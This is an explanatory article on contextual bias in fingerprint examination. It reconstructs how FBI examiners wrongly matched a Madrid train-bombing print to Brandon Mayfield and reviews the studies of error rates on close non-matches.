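# Contextual bias in forensic examination and the Brandon Mayfield misidentification

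## What does a fingerprint examiner do, and what can sway the judgment?

Contextual bias is a shift in an expert's judgment of the evidence caused by information other than the evidence. The best-documented example dates from 2004, when the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had nothing to do with them. Understanding the error requires knowing how fingerprint examiners work. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the official inquiry by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, describes the FBI's methods of the time in detail.

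### Prints and the detail in them

The skin of the fingers has fine raised lines called friction ridges, which form before birth and keep their pattern for life, apart from the effects of scars and growth. A latent print is a mark that this skin leaves by chance on an object. It is usually partial and blurred, and laboratories often need powder or chemicals to make it visible. An exemplar is a print taken deliberately from a known person, for instance by rolling an inked finger across a card after an arrest. The exemplar is normally much clearer than the latent print, which causes much of the difficulty in comparing them.

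Examiners work from the premise that ridge detail is unique to each person, even within a very small patch of skin. Critics dispute whether anyone has proved this. Even if it is true, the examiner sees only a print, and the less clear the print is, the less of that unique detail it preserves. A print can be distorted when a plastic bag wrinkles under the finger or the finger touches twice. Some chemicals fill in gaps, so that a ridge that ends looks like one that forks, while others leave breaks in a continuous ridge.

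Fingerprint detail comes in three levels. Level 1 is the overall flow of the ridges, which forms loops, whorls and arches. Many people share these patterns, so Level 1 can rule a person out but cannot identify anyone. Level 2 consists of minutiae (the points where a ridge ends, splits or forms a dot) and the ridge paths between them. A full fingerprint may hold 75 to 175 minutiae, and most comparison work concerns them. Level 3 covers pores, the shape of ridge edges and other very fine features. Examiners disagree about how far to trust these features, because pressure, residue and processing change how they look from one impression to the next. Dusty Clark, an examiner who later advised the Inspector General, wrote in 1999 that no definitive study had tested whether the detail seen at that scale is real or an accident of the print.

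If the police have a suspect, the examiner compares that person's exemplars first. If they have no suspect, or the suspect's prints do not match, the examiner searches a database. The FBI's database in 2004 was IAFIS, the Integrated Automated Fingerprint Identification System, which held the prints of over 47 million people. The examiner marks the position and direction of selected minutiae on a screen, and the program scores the stored prints against that pattern and returns a list of 10 or 20 candidates ranked by score. The program does not identify the print, and it does not use Level 3 detail or the path a ridge follows between two minutiae. The examiner must still compare the candidates by eye.

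### The four steps of ACE-V

The standard method goes by the initials of its steps: analysis, comparison, evaluation, verification.

During analysis, the examiner looks only at the latent print, decides whether it has enough detail to be worth comparing, works out what may have distorted it, and identifies its features. The examiner does this first so that the exemplar won't suggest features. Stephen Meagher, a unit chief in the FBI's fingerprint section, testified in 2002 that the order serves to "limit or try to restrict any bias". David Ashbaugh, whose textbook the FBI's procedures cited, gave the same reason and advised examiners to write down their analysis of a complex print before turning to the exemplar. FBI policy in 2004 did not require this record.

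In practice, the order was also less strict than it sounds. Several examiners told the Office of the Inspector General that they went back and forth, revising their reading of the latent print after looking at the exemplar. The psychologists Busey and Dror acknowledge in *Special Abilities and Vulnerabilities in Forensic Expertise* that an exemplar can direct attention to parts of an unclear print that deserve a second look. But without a written record, it is very hard to tell afterwards which features the examiner found before seeing the exemplar and which only after.

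In the comparison step, the examiner studies the two prints side by side, ridge by ridge. For each minutia in the latent print, the examiner looks for a counterpart of the same type, pointing the same way, in the same place, with the same number of ridges between it and its neighbours. In the evaluation step, the examiner draws a conclusion from this comparison. In verification, which the FBI required for every identification, another qualified examiner examines the prints again to catch mistakes. The FBI called this second examination independent in its rules, although the verifier knew that a colleague had already declared a match.

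### The conclusions, and the one discrepancy rule

The FBI followed guidelines from a working group of examiners that it sponsored. The guidelines allowed three conclusions. Identification meant that the two prints came from the same source and from no other finger in the world. FBI examiners stated an identification with complete certainty or not at all. Exclusion meant that the prints came from different sources, and inconclusive meant that the examiner could not reach either conclusion.

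An examiner could also declare at the analysis stage that a latent print had "no value" because it held too little detail to identify anybody. Some FBI examiners also gave this verdict later, when they had compared two good prints and could not decide, although the guidelines called for an inconclusive result. A finding that was supposed to be about the latent print alone therefore sometimes depended on how the comparison had gone.

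Under the "one discrepancy rule", a single discrepancy between the prints was enough to exclude. The guidelines defined a discrepancy as a difference that arises because the prints have different sources, so distortion did not count. An examiner therefore had to decide what caused a difference before applying the rule, which is more or less the question the rule ought to help answer. FBI examiners took the rule to mean that they needed an explanation for every difference before they could declare an identification, but the guidelines had no criteria for a good explanation. Examiners readily discounted differences in pores and ridge edges. They found it much harder to explain away a fork in the latent print where the exemplar shows one unbroken ridge.

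The official vocabulary has since become more modest. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) Standards Board now sets out the terms for American examiners in its *Standard for Friction Ridge Examination Conclusions* (2025). An earlier ballot draft with the same title (AAFS Standards Board, 2023) listed five conclusions because it separated out inconclusive results that lean one way or the other. It also required examiners to state a conclusion as an opinion and forbade them to claim "100% certainty". The published standard does not cover how examiners decide how much weight to give their findings, which remains a matter of personal judgment. One American crime laboratory's procedure, *Friction Ridge Analysis and Comparison* (2025), keeps the three older conclusions and defines an identification partly by what the examiner "would not expect to see" in a print from another source.

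### From "similar" to "same source"

No two impressions are exact copies, even when the same finger made both, so the examiner always has to judge how similar they are and turn that into a yes or a no. Busey and Dror suggest that examiners follow an unspoken rule, which is roughly to say yes when the two prints are more alike than any close non-match they have come across. A close non-match is a print from a different person that looks very like the latent print. If that is right, the threshold depends on what each examiner happens to have seen and remembered.

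Some countries have tried to set the threshold as a number of matching minutiae. A 2002 survey found European minimums of between 8 and 16. The FBI had no minimum, but a supervisor had to approve an identification based on fewer than 12. Defenders of the FBI's approach said that a count does not reflect how clear or rare the features are, and that nobody had validated any particular number. Critics answered that without objective criteria two examiners may well reach different results, and that research on how rare the features are was also lacking. Both complaints seem fair, and together they leave the examiner with no measured line between "similar" and "same source". Ashbaugh said openly in his textbook that the examiner's opinion is subjective.

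Fingerprint examiners seldom find out when they were wrong, so they lack the feedback that helps many other experts improve their subjective judgments. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, contrasts this with fields where aircraft crash or patients die. In legal cases the truth is usually unknown, and a wrongful conviction looks the same from the outside as a sound one. Meagher testified in 2002 that the FBI had made an erroneous identification about once every 11 years on average. That figure can only include errors that somebody noticed, and the Inspector General did not try to confirm it.

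To measure accuracy, researchers need tests to which they know the answers. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent large test that used exemplars returned by searches of the FBI's current database. Each of the 156 participating examiners received 100 pairs of prints, according to *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026).

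### Bias, noise and an ambiguous mark

Contextual bias affects honest, skilled examiners, usually without their noticing. It is easy to confuse with fraud, where an examiner knowingly reports a false match, or with incompetence, where an examiner lacks the skill to read a print correctly in any context. Dror argues that experience can make the bias worse, since it gives the expert more expectations to bring to the evidence.

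Noise is variation in judgments of the same evidence that has no consistent direction. An examiner who compares the same borderline pair of prints on two different days, with the same information each time, may reach different answers. Bias shifts judgments in a consistent direction. Suppose half of a large group of examiners hear that the suspect has confessed, and they declare more identifications than the other half on the same prints. The difference between the halves is bias, and the variation within each half is largely noise. Either could make one examiner change a judgment, so a single change shows little about which one caused it.

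Expectation can alter what a person sees as well as what the person concludes. Busey and Dror illustrate this with an upright stroke followed closely by a shape like a 3. People read the mark as B when it sits between an A and a C, and as 13 when it sits between a 12 and a 14. Busey and Dror also cite an experiment that kept the surroundings the same and changed only the viewers' motives. People with a reason to want a number saw 13, and people with a reason to want a letter saw B.

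Many marks in a fingerprint can be read in more than one way. When a ridge stops in a latent print, it may end there in the skin, which would make it a minutia, or it may continue where the finger failed to print it. A careful examiner looks at the neighbouring ridges, which tend to close in around a true ending, but in a smudged area they may not settle the question. An examiner who has just seen an ending at that spot in the exemplar will be inclined to see one in the latent print too. If the exemplar shows an unbroken ridge, the examiner can easily attribute the stop to poor printing. This is dangerous because either reading makes the two prints agree.

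### How outside information reaches the examiner

The exemplar can be one source of bias. An examiner may read features into the latent print because they are visible in the exemplar, then count them as points of agreement, which is circular reasoning. Since examiners must see both prints to compare them, laboratories can control only when the examiner sees the exemplar.

Facts about the case are another matter. A confession or a criminal record may say something about whether a suspect is guilty, but neither says anything about where a ridge ends. Examiners hear such things anyway. Dror cites research in which fingerprint experts received information about the suspect's criminal history over 40 per cent of the time. (Whether an examiner should ever make use of case facts is a dispute of its own.)

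The computer's ranking of candidates may also sway an examiner. FBI examiners told the Office of the Inspector General that a large gap in score between the first candidate and the rest suggested that the first was the source of the print. They had some grounds for this. When a search ended in an identification, examiners identified the top candidate over 80 per cent of the time, and one of the top three over 90 per cent. However, no FBI procedure made the score a criterion for declaring a match. The ranking was probably good, but the percentages record what examiners decided, and the examiners evidently knew the scores. We therefore can't tell how much of the agreement came from the prints and how much from the list.

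Finally, a colleague's conclusion can sway an examiner. FBI verifiers always knew the first examiner's conclusion before they began. Staff described a refusal to verify as extremely unusual. Refusals could have been rare because first examiners were nearly always right, or because verifiers tended to go along with them.

Dror's longer list has eight sources of bias: the evidence itself (such as a horrific crime scene), reference materials, contextual information, expectations from past cases, the organisation, training, personal factors, and human nature in general. The exemplar is a reference material. Case facts, a colleague's verdict and a candidate's ranking are contextual information, although an examiner who has often seen top candidates prove correct would also form expectations from those past cases. The remaining sources mostly concern who the examiner is and where the examiner works,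 and controlling the flow of information does much less to reduce them.

Lawyers and psychologists had made the general argument before the Mayfield error. Risinger, Saks and colleagues (2002), in *The Daubert/Kumho Implications of Observer Effects in Forensic Science*, reviewed how other sciences guard against observers' expectations and desires. They concluded that forensic science was far behind most fields in doing so, and proposed blind testing among other remedies. A warning had also come from within the fingerprint trade. Ashbaugh's 1999 textbook cautioned that looking at the clear print first could make the brain see details in the murky one that may not be there. The FBI Laboratory's procedures cited that book when the Madrid print arrived in March 2004.

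## How did the FBI match a Madrid fingerprint to the wrong man?

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed several commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people and injuring more than 1,400. The same day, the Spanish National Police found a stolen van near a station the trains had served, and in the van a blue plastic bag containing detonators and remnants of explosive. The bag had many fingerprints on it, but the police thought only two were good enough to identify anyone, and labeled them Latent Fingerprint 17 and Latent Fingerprint 20. The FBI matched print 17 to Brandon Mayfield, and the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General later reconstructed almost day by day how this happened.

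### The search and the identification

On Saturday, two days after the bombing, Interpol sent the FBI Laboratory digital images of 14 latent prints. Michael Wieners, who headed one of the lab's latent print units, took the request and asked for help from Terry Green, a supervisor with long experience of database searches. The first images were too low in resolution and lacked a scale. Better ones arrived on Sunday, and Green marked features on the usable prints to search for matches in IAFIS, the FBI's fingerprint database. He marked seven minutiae on print 17.

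On Monday Green searched three files, which held the prints of people arrested for crimes, people fingerprinted for civil reasons such as military service, and suspected terrorists. On Tuesday 16 March he began comparing the candidates by eye. He found no match in the civil or terrorist files. The criminal file had produced 20 candidates, and Green began to think the one ranked fourth was a match. He asked Wieners to look at the two prints side by side on the screen, and Wieners said the comparison looked good. Green then concluded that the same finger had made both. As was normal in the unit, he stopped comparing print 17 with the other candidates.

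At that point, Green knew the candidate only by an FBI number and a left index fingerprint. The record for that number identified him as Brandon Bieri Mayfield and showed that his prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager for a car burglary, a charge that did not lead to a conviction. Green ordered the original inked cards from that arrest and from Mayfield's later Army service, and believed they confirmed the match.

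Wieners assigned the verification to John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years of experience working for the laboratory on contract. Massey waited for the inked cards and verified the identification on Friday 19 March. Wieners also agreed, although he had not made a full examination. One area at the upper left of the print had given him "heartburn from the get-go". Two more examiners looked at the prints informally around this time. Both noticed differences as well as similarities, and neither had time to finish. One of them thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing.

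That afternoon the FBI put Mayfield, by then a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, under 24-hour surveillance. Agents later secretly searched his home and office. They found nothing that tied him to the bombing and no record of recent travel abroad. By mid-April they still accepted the match and were leaning towards the theory that Mayfield had touched the bag in the United States and someone else had carried it to Europe.

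### The Spanish objection, the arrest and the release

On 13 April the Spanish police laboratory reported that its own comparison with Mayfield's prints was "negativo". The FBI examiners were unsure what this meant, since the Spanish used the word for both exclusions and inconclusive comparisons. Green and Wieners re-examined the prints, and on 15 April the FBI laboratory told the bureau's counterterrorism division that it was "absolutely confident" in the match. Nobody at the FBI laboratory had yet asked what the Spanish objections were. The next day, the director of the Spanish laboratory explained that the number of ridges between two points near the upper left of the print did not agree with Mayfield's finger, and neither did the length of a small ridge in the same area.

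Wieners flew to Madrid and on 21 April presented the FBI's case to about ten Spanish officials. A Spanish examiner replied that they had found eight points of similarity, but that the upper left of the print and the ridges at the very bottom did not fit. Wieners had an explanation for each difference. Accounts of how the meeting ended conflict. Wieners and an FBI colleague left expecting the Spanish to agree, and the FBI later told a court it believed that the Spanish "felt satisfied" with the identification. Two of the Spanish officials denied that anyone on their side had agreed, and said they had admired the presentation and promised to look again. Three Spanish teams then re-examined the print, and by early May they too had found differences they could not reconcile with Mayfield's.

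Reporters began asking about an American suspect on 4 May. The FBI feared that Mayfield would flee or destroy evidence, and on 6 May it arrested him as a material witness, a status that lets a court hold someone to secure their testimony. Officials did not think they had enough evidence to charge him with a crime. Mayfield told the judge that the fingerprint was not his. The court appointed an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, whom Mayfield's lawyers had picked from names the FBI Laboratory recommended. On 19 May Moses testified that the print came from Mayfield's left index finger. He cited 16 corresponding minutiae and called the identification "quite difficult".

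On the same day, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had matched print 17 to the right middle finger of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The police had also matched print 20, from the same bag, to his right thumb. They already had his fingerprints because of an immigration violation, and they had found documents with his name in the ruins of an apartment where suspects in the bombing had blown themselves up on 3 April. The court released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May, after two weeks in jail.

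The FBI Laboratory took longer to withdraw the match. Wieners recalled that his "heart sank" when he saw that Daoud's print fitted the troublesome upper left area. Green still thought the print was Mayfield's, and two other examiners suggested that Mayfield had made the lower part and Daoud the upper. Four examiners worked through the night of 23 May and declared that the print had "no value" for identification, which withdrew the match but did not clear Mayfield. On 24 May the court dismissed the proceeding. The FBI apologised to Mayfield and his family and blamed a substandard image, an explanation it soon dropped. In June its examiners compared the prints again and identified Daoud. Mayfield sued in October 2004, and in November 2006 the government settled for $2 million and a formal apology.

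### Fifteen points, ten of them real

Investigators identified the finger that made the Madrid print, which often doesn't happen after a misidentification. They could therefore check each feature the FBI had relied on against the correct finger. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General did this with the help of three examiners from outside the FBI and described the results in *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, the fourth chapter of its 2006 review.

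On 22 March, Green prepared an enlargement for the Spanish, marking 15 minutiae that he considered common to print 17 and Mayfield's left index finger. The laboratory's official report had listed no features, so the enlargement is the earliest written record of why the FBI thought the prints matched.

Ten of the 15 points corresponded to real features of Daoud's finger, so the two men's fingerprints really were similar at those points, by coincidence. For example, Green's point 6 was a small mark at the bottom centre of the print, and point 5 was a ridge ending three ridges above it and to the right. Mayfield's finger and Daoud's both had a ridge ending there. An examiner could move from point to point across all three images and find roughly consistent directions and ridge counts for as many as ten points. The FBI's examiners later used the same ten to identify Daoud.

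The Inspector General found no systematic study of how often different people's prints look this similar. Published examples of look-alike prints shared at most eight or nine points, and some reached that number only after someone cropped the images to hide the differences. Many American laboratories were comfortable with eight. Moses said that once he had counted eight, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". We should probably not judge examiners too harshly for finding the resemblance striking.

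But the match was weaker than it looked. Matching minutiae should also agree in type, and Green had the type right for only three of the ten. He read five forks in Daoud's finger as endings and one ending as a fork, and he took point 6 for a dot when it was the top of an enclosure, where a ridge splits and soon rejoins. Print 17 was too unclear to establish the type of most of these points. The outside examiners agreed that a match between points of unknown type is weaker evidence of who left the print, so most of the ten should have been given only partial weight.

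The other five points did not match anything on Daoud's finger. Two lay at the outer edge of the print, where a ridge can seem to stop because the impression does. At point 7, Green saw a ridge ending, although the neighbouring ridges did not close in around it. Points 1 and 14 were very unclear. The Inspector General and the three outside examiners found little or nothing in print 17 itself to support any of the five, and concluded that Mayfield's print had suggested them.

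These five brought Green's count to 15, above the FBI's 12-point line, so Green did not need a supervisor's approval. (Wieners would probably have been that supervisor, and he concurred anyway.) The FBI's reported count would also have met Spain's threshold of 12. Dusty Clark, one of the three outside examiners and a supporter of numerical thresholds, replied that a 12-point rule would have prevented the error if properly applied, since there were never 12 points in adequate agreement. That seems right, but a threshold can only help if the examiner counts both honestly and accurately, and here the count was wrong.

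### What Green changed after seeing Mayfield's print

None of this proves the order of events. Green might have seen the five missing features in print 17 before he looked at Mayfield's. But he accidentally left a partial record of his first reading. When he marked minutiae for the IAFIS search, before he had seen any candidate, he gave each one a type. The search coding therefore provides a small natural experiment, in which the same examiner read the same print before and after seeing the exemplar.

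Green coded seven points, four as ridge endings and three as forks. By the time he had compared the print with Mayfield's, he had changed five of them. He turned three forks into endings and one ending into a fork, and he moved another ending down by one ridge. Every change brought print 17 closer to Mayfield's finger. The table shows the six points for which the Inspector General listed both readings of the type, and the last column gives the type on Daoud's finger.

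| Point | Coded before seeing Mayfield's print | Read after seeing it | Daoud's finger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ending | Ending | Fork |
| 3 | Ending | Ending | Fork |
| 4 | Fork | Ending | Fork |
| 5 | Fork | Ending | Ending |
| 12 | Fork | Ending | Fork |
| 13 | Ending | Fork | Ending |

Of the five points Green changed, four were right at first and wrong afterwards. These were points 4, 12 and 13 and the point he moved, which the table leaves out. Only the change at point 5 was an improvement. Across all seven points, his first reading agreed with Daoud's finger on four and his second on only one.

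An examiner who looks twice at a blurred print may well read it differently the second time without being biased, but such random changes would not tend towards a match with Mayfield. If Green had changed five of the seven points at random, he would have picked exactly the five that disagreed with Mayfield's print about one time in 21. This is only a rough guide, since unclear points are more likely to change than clear ones, and the case is being studied because it went wrong. The changes are at least in the direction one would expect if the exemplar influenced Green's reading.

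Some of the changes also have an innocent explanation. Examiners often leave the type of an unclear point open until the comparison, because endings and forks are hard to tell apart in a poor print, and no FBI rule forbade Green to revise his reading. He told investigators that he habitually ignored his search coding when he began a comparison, so that he could see the print afresh. But this meant he never had to ask why his first reading had been wrong. Having to change five of seven points before they fit a suspect is a reason to doubt the match, and Green had set aside the coding that would have let him notice it.

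### Pores and dots

Green and Wieners also relied on Level 3 detail. Green circled five areas of it on the March enlargement and cited seven such details in the version Wieners took to Madrid. Another examiner recalled Green telling him the identification needed this detail. When the Spanish said they did not use it, Wieners took this to mean that their analysis was less thorough.

None of the Level 3 features that the examiners saw in print 17, such as pores and dots, corresponded to anything on Daoud's finger. "Level 3 is what betrayed us here," Wieners told investigators. The resemblance between the two men's fingers explains the ten minutiae, but it did not extend to this scale. The examiners had apparently mistaken accidental marks in print 17 for pores and dots because Mayfield's print had something similar in the same places.

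One of these features was a pair of incipient dots, tiny specks that can appear between ridges. Wieners had found it "very persuasive". The dots appeared in the rolled print from Mayfield's Army record, but not in a flat impression of the same finger taken on the same day, nor in the prints from his teenage arrest. Because they didn't appear consistently in impressions of the same finger, they were weak evidence of who had left print 17. The dots in print 17 were also noticeably further from the nearest minutia than those in the rolled print.

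The more fundamental problem was that the examiners used fine detail selectively. Print 17 was full of small shapes that might have been pores or dots. The examiners marked those that resembled shapes in Mayfield's print as similarities, but seem to have dismissed the many that did not as the usual variation between impressions. If fine detail is too variable for a difference to count against a match, it is also too variable for a similarity to support one. Interpol's guidance on fingerprint methods recommended that examiners who find a similarity in a blurred area ask whether a difference in the same area would have seemed genuine.

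Green said he had not looked for usable Level 3 detail in print 17 until he was comparing it with Mayfield's. He had hundreds of specks to choose from and a clear print beside them, so he was always likely to find a few that agreed. Stephen Meagher, the FBI unit chief who eventually identified Daoud, rated print 17's quality 2 or 3 out of 10 and found no usable Level 3 detail in it.

### The part that did not fit

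The upper left of print 17 contained several clear minutiae, and Mayfield's finger had none of them. Under the one discrepancy rule, this should have ruled Mayfield out unless the examiners had a good explanation. They supposed that the upper left came from a second contact with the bag, called a double touch, either by someone else or by a part of Mayfield's finger, such as the extreme tip, that the inked cards had not captured.

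Double touches do happen, especially on flexible surfaces such as plastic bags, but they usually leave signs where the two impressions meet: ridges that cross or fail to line up, ridges that look too thick, or ends that stick out at the side. Two touches also seldom have the same pressure. The examiners could point to only one sign in print 17, a gap between the upper left and the rest. The ridges flowed consistently across the gap, and the pressure looked the same throughout. The ridges could even be traced from the centre of the print up the right-hand side and round into the disputed area. The Spanish later attributed the gap to an imperfection in the process used to make the print visible.

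The double-touch explanation required a second finger or fingertip to land in just the right place, with matching ridge flow and pressure, and leave no trace at the join. This was possible, but the Inspector General objected to the examiners' certainty. An FBI identification had to be certain, and the examiners could hardly be more certain of the match than of the double touch it depended on. An inconclusive result would have been more appropriate.

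Moses's account shows how such an explanation can arise. When he first analysed print 17, he could not tell whether the upper left came from the same finger as the rest. During the comparison, he found two prominent minutiae there that were "nowhere to be found" in Mayfield's prints, and he concluded that the area might belong to a different finger or another person. The only thing he had learned in between was that the area did not match Mayfield, so he was explaining away evidence against a match by assuming that Mayfield had made the print.

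Some of the other differences were in the shape of the ridges. At the very bottom of print 17, the ridges curved up like a cup, whereas in Mayfield's print they were flat or slightly mounded. The Spanish had emphasized this difference in April, but the three outside examiners disagreed about its importance because that part of the print was unclear and a bent finger can distort it.

The distances between minutiae were harder to dismiss. Clark measured 1.52 millimetres between points 2 and 3 in print 17, but 1.09 millimetres in Mayfield's, which is 28 per cent less. Green said he had noticed some of these discrepancies and attributed them to the finger slipping or twisting on the bag. But skin stretches very little over such short distances. Slipping should also distort neighbouring measurements in roughly the same way, but these differed in opposite directions. The vertical distance from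 point 2 to point 6 was larger in print 17 than in Mayfield's print (5.28 millimetres against 5.13), while the vertical distance from point 2 to point 14 was smaller (3.61 against 3.78).

Each explanation was plausible alone, which may be why the examiners accepted them one after another. Meagher thought that most examiners would give up on a match after finding three or more dissimilarities, but this was his own rule of thumb, and other examiners had not heard of it. The FBI's procedures did not require Green to consider the explanations together.

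We should be a little careful with this part of the analysis because the FBI examiners kept no record of which differences they noticed in March or how they explained them, so investigators had to rely on memory. The outside examiners also knew that Mayfield was innocent when they judged the differences to be serious, so hindsight may have biased them. The best evidence against this concern is that the Spanish laboratory's examiners objected to the upper left and the bottom of the print in April, weeks before anyone had compared it with Daoud's.

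### Why a large database finds close non-matches

When an examiner compares a latent print with the ten fingers of one innocent suspect, a close resemblance is very unlikely. A database search makes one much more likely, because it picks the most similar prints out of an enormous number. If the true source is in the database, it should be among them. The other results are the most similar prints the program could find from other fingers.

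Ten corresponding minutiae are weaker evidence when a database search produced the candidate than when the police already suspected that person for other reasons. Suppose that one finger in 100 million resembles print 17 as closely as Mayfield's did. The chance that an innocent suspect has such a finger would be about one in ten million. The FBI's databases held over 470 million fingerprints in 2004, so a search of them all would be expected to find four or five. Nobody knows the real frequency, but whatever it is, the expected number of look-alikes grows in proportion to the size of the database.

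Daoud's prints were not in IAFIS, so all 20 candidates were wrong even though the program had worked as designed. Ken Smith, an examiner who spent 14 years on the board that investigated complaints against certified examiners in the United States, recalled 25 to 30 erroneous identifications in that time, all but one of which began with a computer search. This suggests that computer searches may make errors more likely, though a firmer conclusion would require knowing what share of ordinary casework begins with one.

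Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022), in *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training*, expect examiners to encounter more close non-matches (similar prints from different sources) as databases keep growing. Few training materials or proficiency tests include them because they take so long to find. To provide examples, the researchers built a library of about 5,500 marks from 100 volunteers, and police laboratories in several countries searched their own databases for prints that looked like these marks.

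Ten experts with experience of close non-matches helped choose the areas of skin most likely to produce them. Print 17 fits their criteria rather well. They favoured arches, which is print 17's pattern, and clusters of six to ten minutiae with a small ambiguous feature nearby. Eldridge and colleagues cite the Mayfield error for the second criterion. The mark at point 6 stood out, so an examiner would naturally give it a lot of weight, but it could be read as either a dot or part of an enclosure. The criteria began as the experts' opinions, and the library was meant partly to test them.

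### How often do examiners get such pairs wrong?

The highest error rates come from a mandatory proficiency test in China, taken by 125 fingerprint agencies and studied by Jay Koehler and Shiquan Liu. The test included two close non-matches. According to Duke Law's abstract of *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches* (2020), 17 of 107 results on one pair were false identifications (15.9 per cent), as were 27 of 96 on the other (28.1 per cent). Because there were so few results, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, running from 9.5 to 24.2 per cent for the first pair and from 19.4 to 38.2 per cent for the second.

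Eldridge and colleagues note that two earlier studies had also used the first of these pairs. In one, 11 of 124 examiners (about 9 per cent) wrongly declared a match, and in the other, 3 of 29 (about 10 per cent) did. The Chinese agencies did somewhat worse on this pair, but it misled a fair number of examiners in the earlier studies too. A 2012 test that included five close non-matches from a database of about 600 million fingerprint images produced a much lower false positive rate, 2.2 per cent among 158 experts.

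The newest large study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, looks even more reassuring. It used the FBI's current database, and 80 of each examiner's 100 pairs came from different fingers. Only 0.2 per cent of responses on those pairs were erroneous identifications, and one participant made most of them. The researchers had worried that the new system, which is larger than IAFIS and better at finding similar prints, would lead to more false matches than in their earlier study. They found no evidence of an increase, and suggest that the precautions some laboratories now take with database candidates may be working.

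The rates of 0.2 per cent and 28 per cent can both be right because they measure different things. The American figure is an average over many pairs, and even the best candidate from a huge database is often easy to exclude. The Chinese figures describe two pairs chosen for their closeness, one of which had already misled examiners elsewhere. The studies also differed in who took part and under what conditions, so the gap can't be attributed to closeness alone. For an examiner in Green's position, with ten minutiae lining up on the screen, the higher figures are probably a better guide to the risk of a false match.

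The American study also found that no two examiners made the same erroneous identification, although different examiners often judged the same pair of prints. In the Mayfield case, Massey, Wieners and Moses all repeated Green's erroneous identification.

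## Which information misled the examiners, and when?

Mayfield's lawsuit alleged that his Muslim faith had influenced the FBI's fingerprint laboratory, and many people think the FBI tied him to a bombing because of his religion. Whether his faith could have influenced the examiners depends on what they knew about him at each stage. They knew almost nothing about him when Green declared the match on 16 March and Massey verified it on 19 March. They had learned a good deal by mid-April, when the laboratory stood by the match after the Spanish police disagreed.

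### What Green knew when he declared the match

In its first message, Interpol told the laboratory only that the prints came from the investigation of the train bombings. The database's candidate lists contained no names, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*. Green said he opened Mayfield's identification record only after he had reached his conclusion. The record did not mention Mayfield's religion, occupation, address or marriage, or list any Arabic or Muslim alias.

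On 19 March, after the laboratory had reported a verified match, FBI agents in Portland learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and that his wife was born in Egypt. The next day they learned that he had represented Jeffrey Battle in a child custody dispute. Battle, a member of the Portland Seven, had received an 18-year sentence for conspiring to levy war against the United States. Most of the group had allegedly plotted to fight American forces in Afghanistan. The Inspector General found no sign that anyone at the FBI had known of Mayfield's faith earlier.

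We have only Green's word for when he opened the record, but the timing hardly matters because the record contained nothing about religion. Prejudice against Muslims therefore can't explain the original match or Massey's verification of it.

### Explanations that blamed the evidence

The FBI first blamed the quality of the digital image. But the image had a resolution of over 1,000 pixels per inch, which met the profession's guidelines, and Green said that a better copy would not have changed his examination.

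Wieners and Meagher also maintained that the plastic bag would have prevented the error if Spain had let them examine it. They said it would have shown that one hand left prints 17 and 20 in a single grasp, and the laboratory already knew that Mayfield had not left print 20. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General was not persuaded, because the prints lay well apart on the flattened bag, nobody could reconstruct how it had been folded, and the Spanish police inferred a single grasp only after they had matched both prints to Daoud. Wieners also had not asked to see the bag when he was in Madrid.

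For a while the laboratory also said that creases had divided print 17 into pieces too small to identify. But three examiners later matched it to Daoud, and each charted about 20 points.

The FBI then turned to explanations about the examiners' state of mind, which came from a panel of seven outside experts that its laboratory convened for two days in June 2004. The Massachusetts Bar Association's *Fingerprint Identification and Its Aura of Infallibility* lists them as the suggestive effect of the database match, the pressure of a very high-profile case, and the verifiers' knowledge of their colleague's conclusion.

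### Did the database or the pressure mislead Green?

The panel members interviewed Green, Wieners and Meagher, and each wrote a separate report. *Report on the Erroneous Fingerprint Individualization in the Madrid Train Bombing Case* (Stacey, 2005) summarised their views. They agreed that ACE-V was a sound method but that the examiners had applied it badly. In particular, Green had searched the database before completing his analysis of print 17. The panel thought that the power of the database match and the pressure of the case had then led him to expect the prints to agree.

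The Justice Department's Inspector General rejected the argument about the database. Mayfield was only fourth on the list, so the program had not singled him out. Green had found no match in two other files, or for at least seven other prints from Spain, and he knew that most searches fail. *Background for the Office of the Inspector General's Analysis of Fingerprint Issues* reports that the laboratory had made about 1,200 identifications from such searches since 1999, a small fraction of the searches it ran. Successful searches usually matched one of the top three candidates, so trusting the ranking should have made Green slightly less inclined to pick Mayfield.

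This seems a good answer to the claim that the ranking swayed Green, but a weaker one to the possibility that the program's choice influenced him more once he had noticed the resemblance himself. The program had searched for the minutiae that Green had marked, so its agreement with him was not independent evidence. An examiner might still feel that a computer had picked this man out of millions and that he had then confirmed the choice by eye. The record does not show whether Green reasoned this way.

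The search contributed to the error by turning up a close non-match. This made the comparison harder, which is different from biasing the examiner.

On pressure, the Inspector General argued that the laboratory handles many high-profile cases without error, and that Green was under no more pressure to identify print 17 than to identify the seven other prints he searched without success. This shows that pressure alone was not enough to produce a false match, but it could still have contributed. We would expect pressure to matter most when a candidate looks nearly good enough, and print 17 may have been the only one of the eight with such a candidate.

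The Inspector General did accept that the nature of the crime could cause such errors in future, partly because of how the laboratory reported doubtful comparisons. When an examiner gave a "no value" verdict after an undecided comparison, the laboratory would not normally tell investigators about a suspect it could not rule out. In a terrorism case, the examiner then had to choose between declaring a match and leaving investigators unaware of someone who might be a bomber. The outside examiners who advised the inquiry agreed that this could lead an examiner to declare a match that was not justified. A properly reported inconclusive result would have given the examiner another option.

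The Inspector General's explanation starts with the ten points on Mayfield's finger that did resemble print 17. The five charted points missing from Daoud's finger and the recoded points suggest that this resemblance led Green into circular reasoning.

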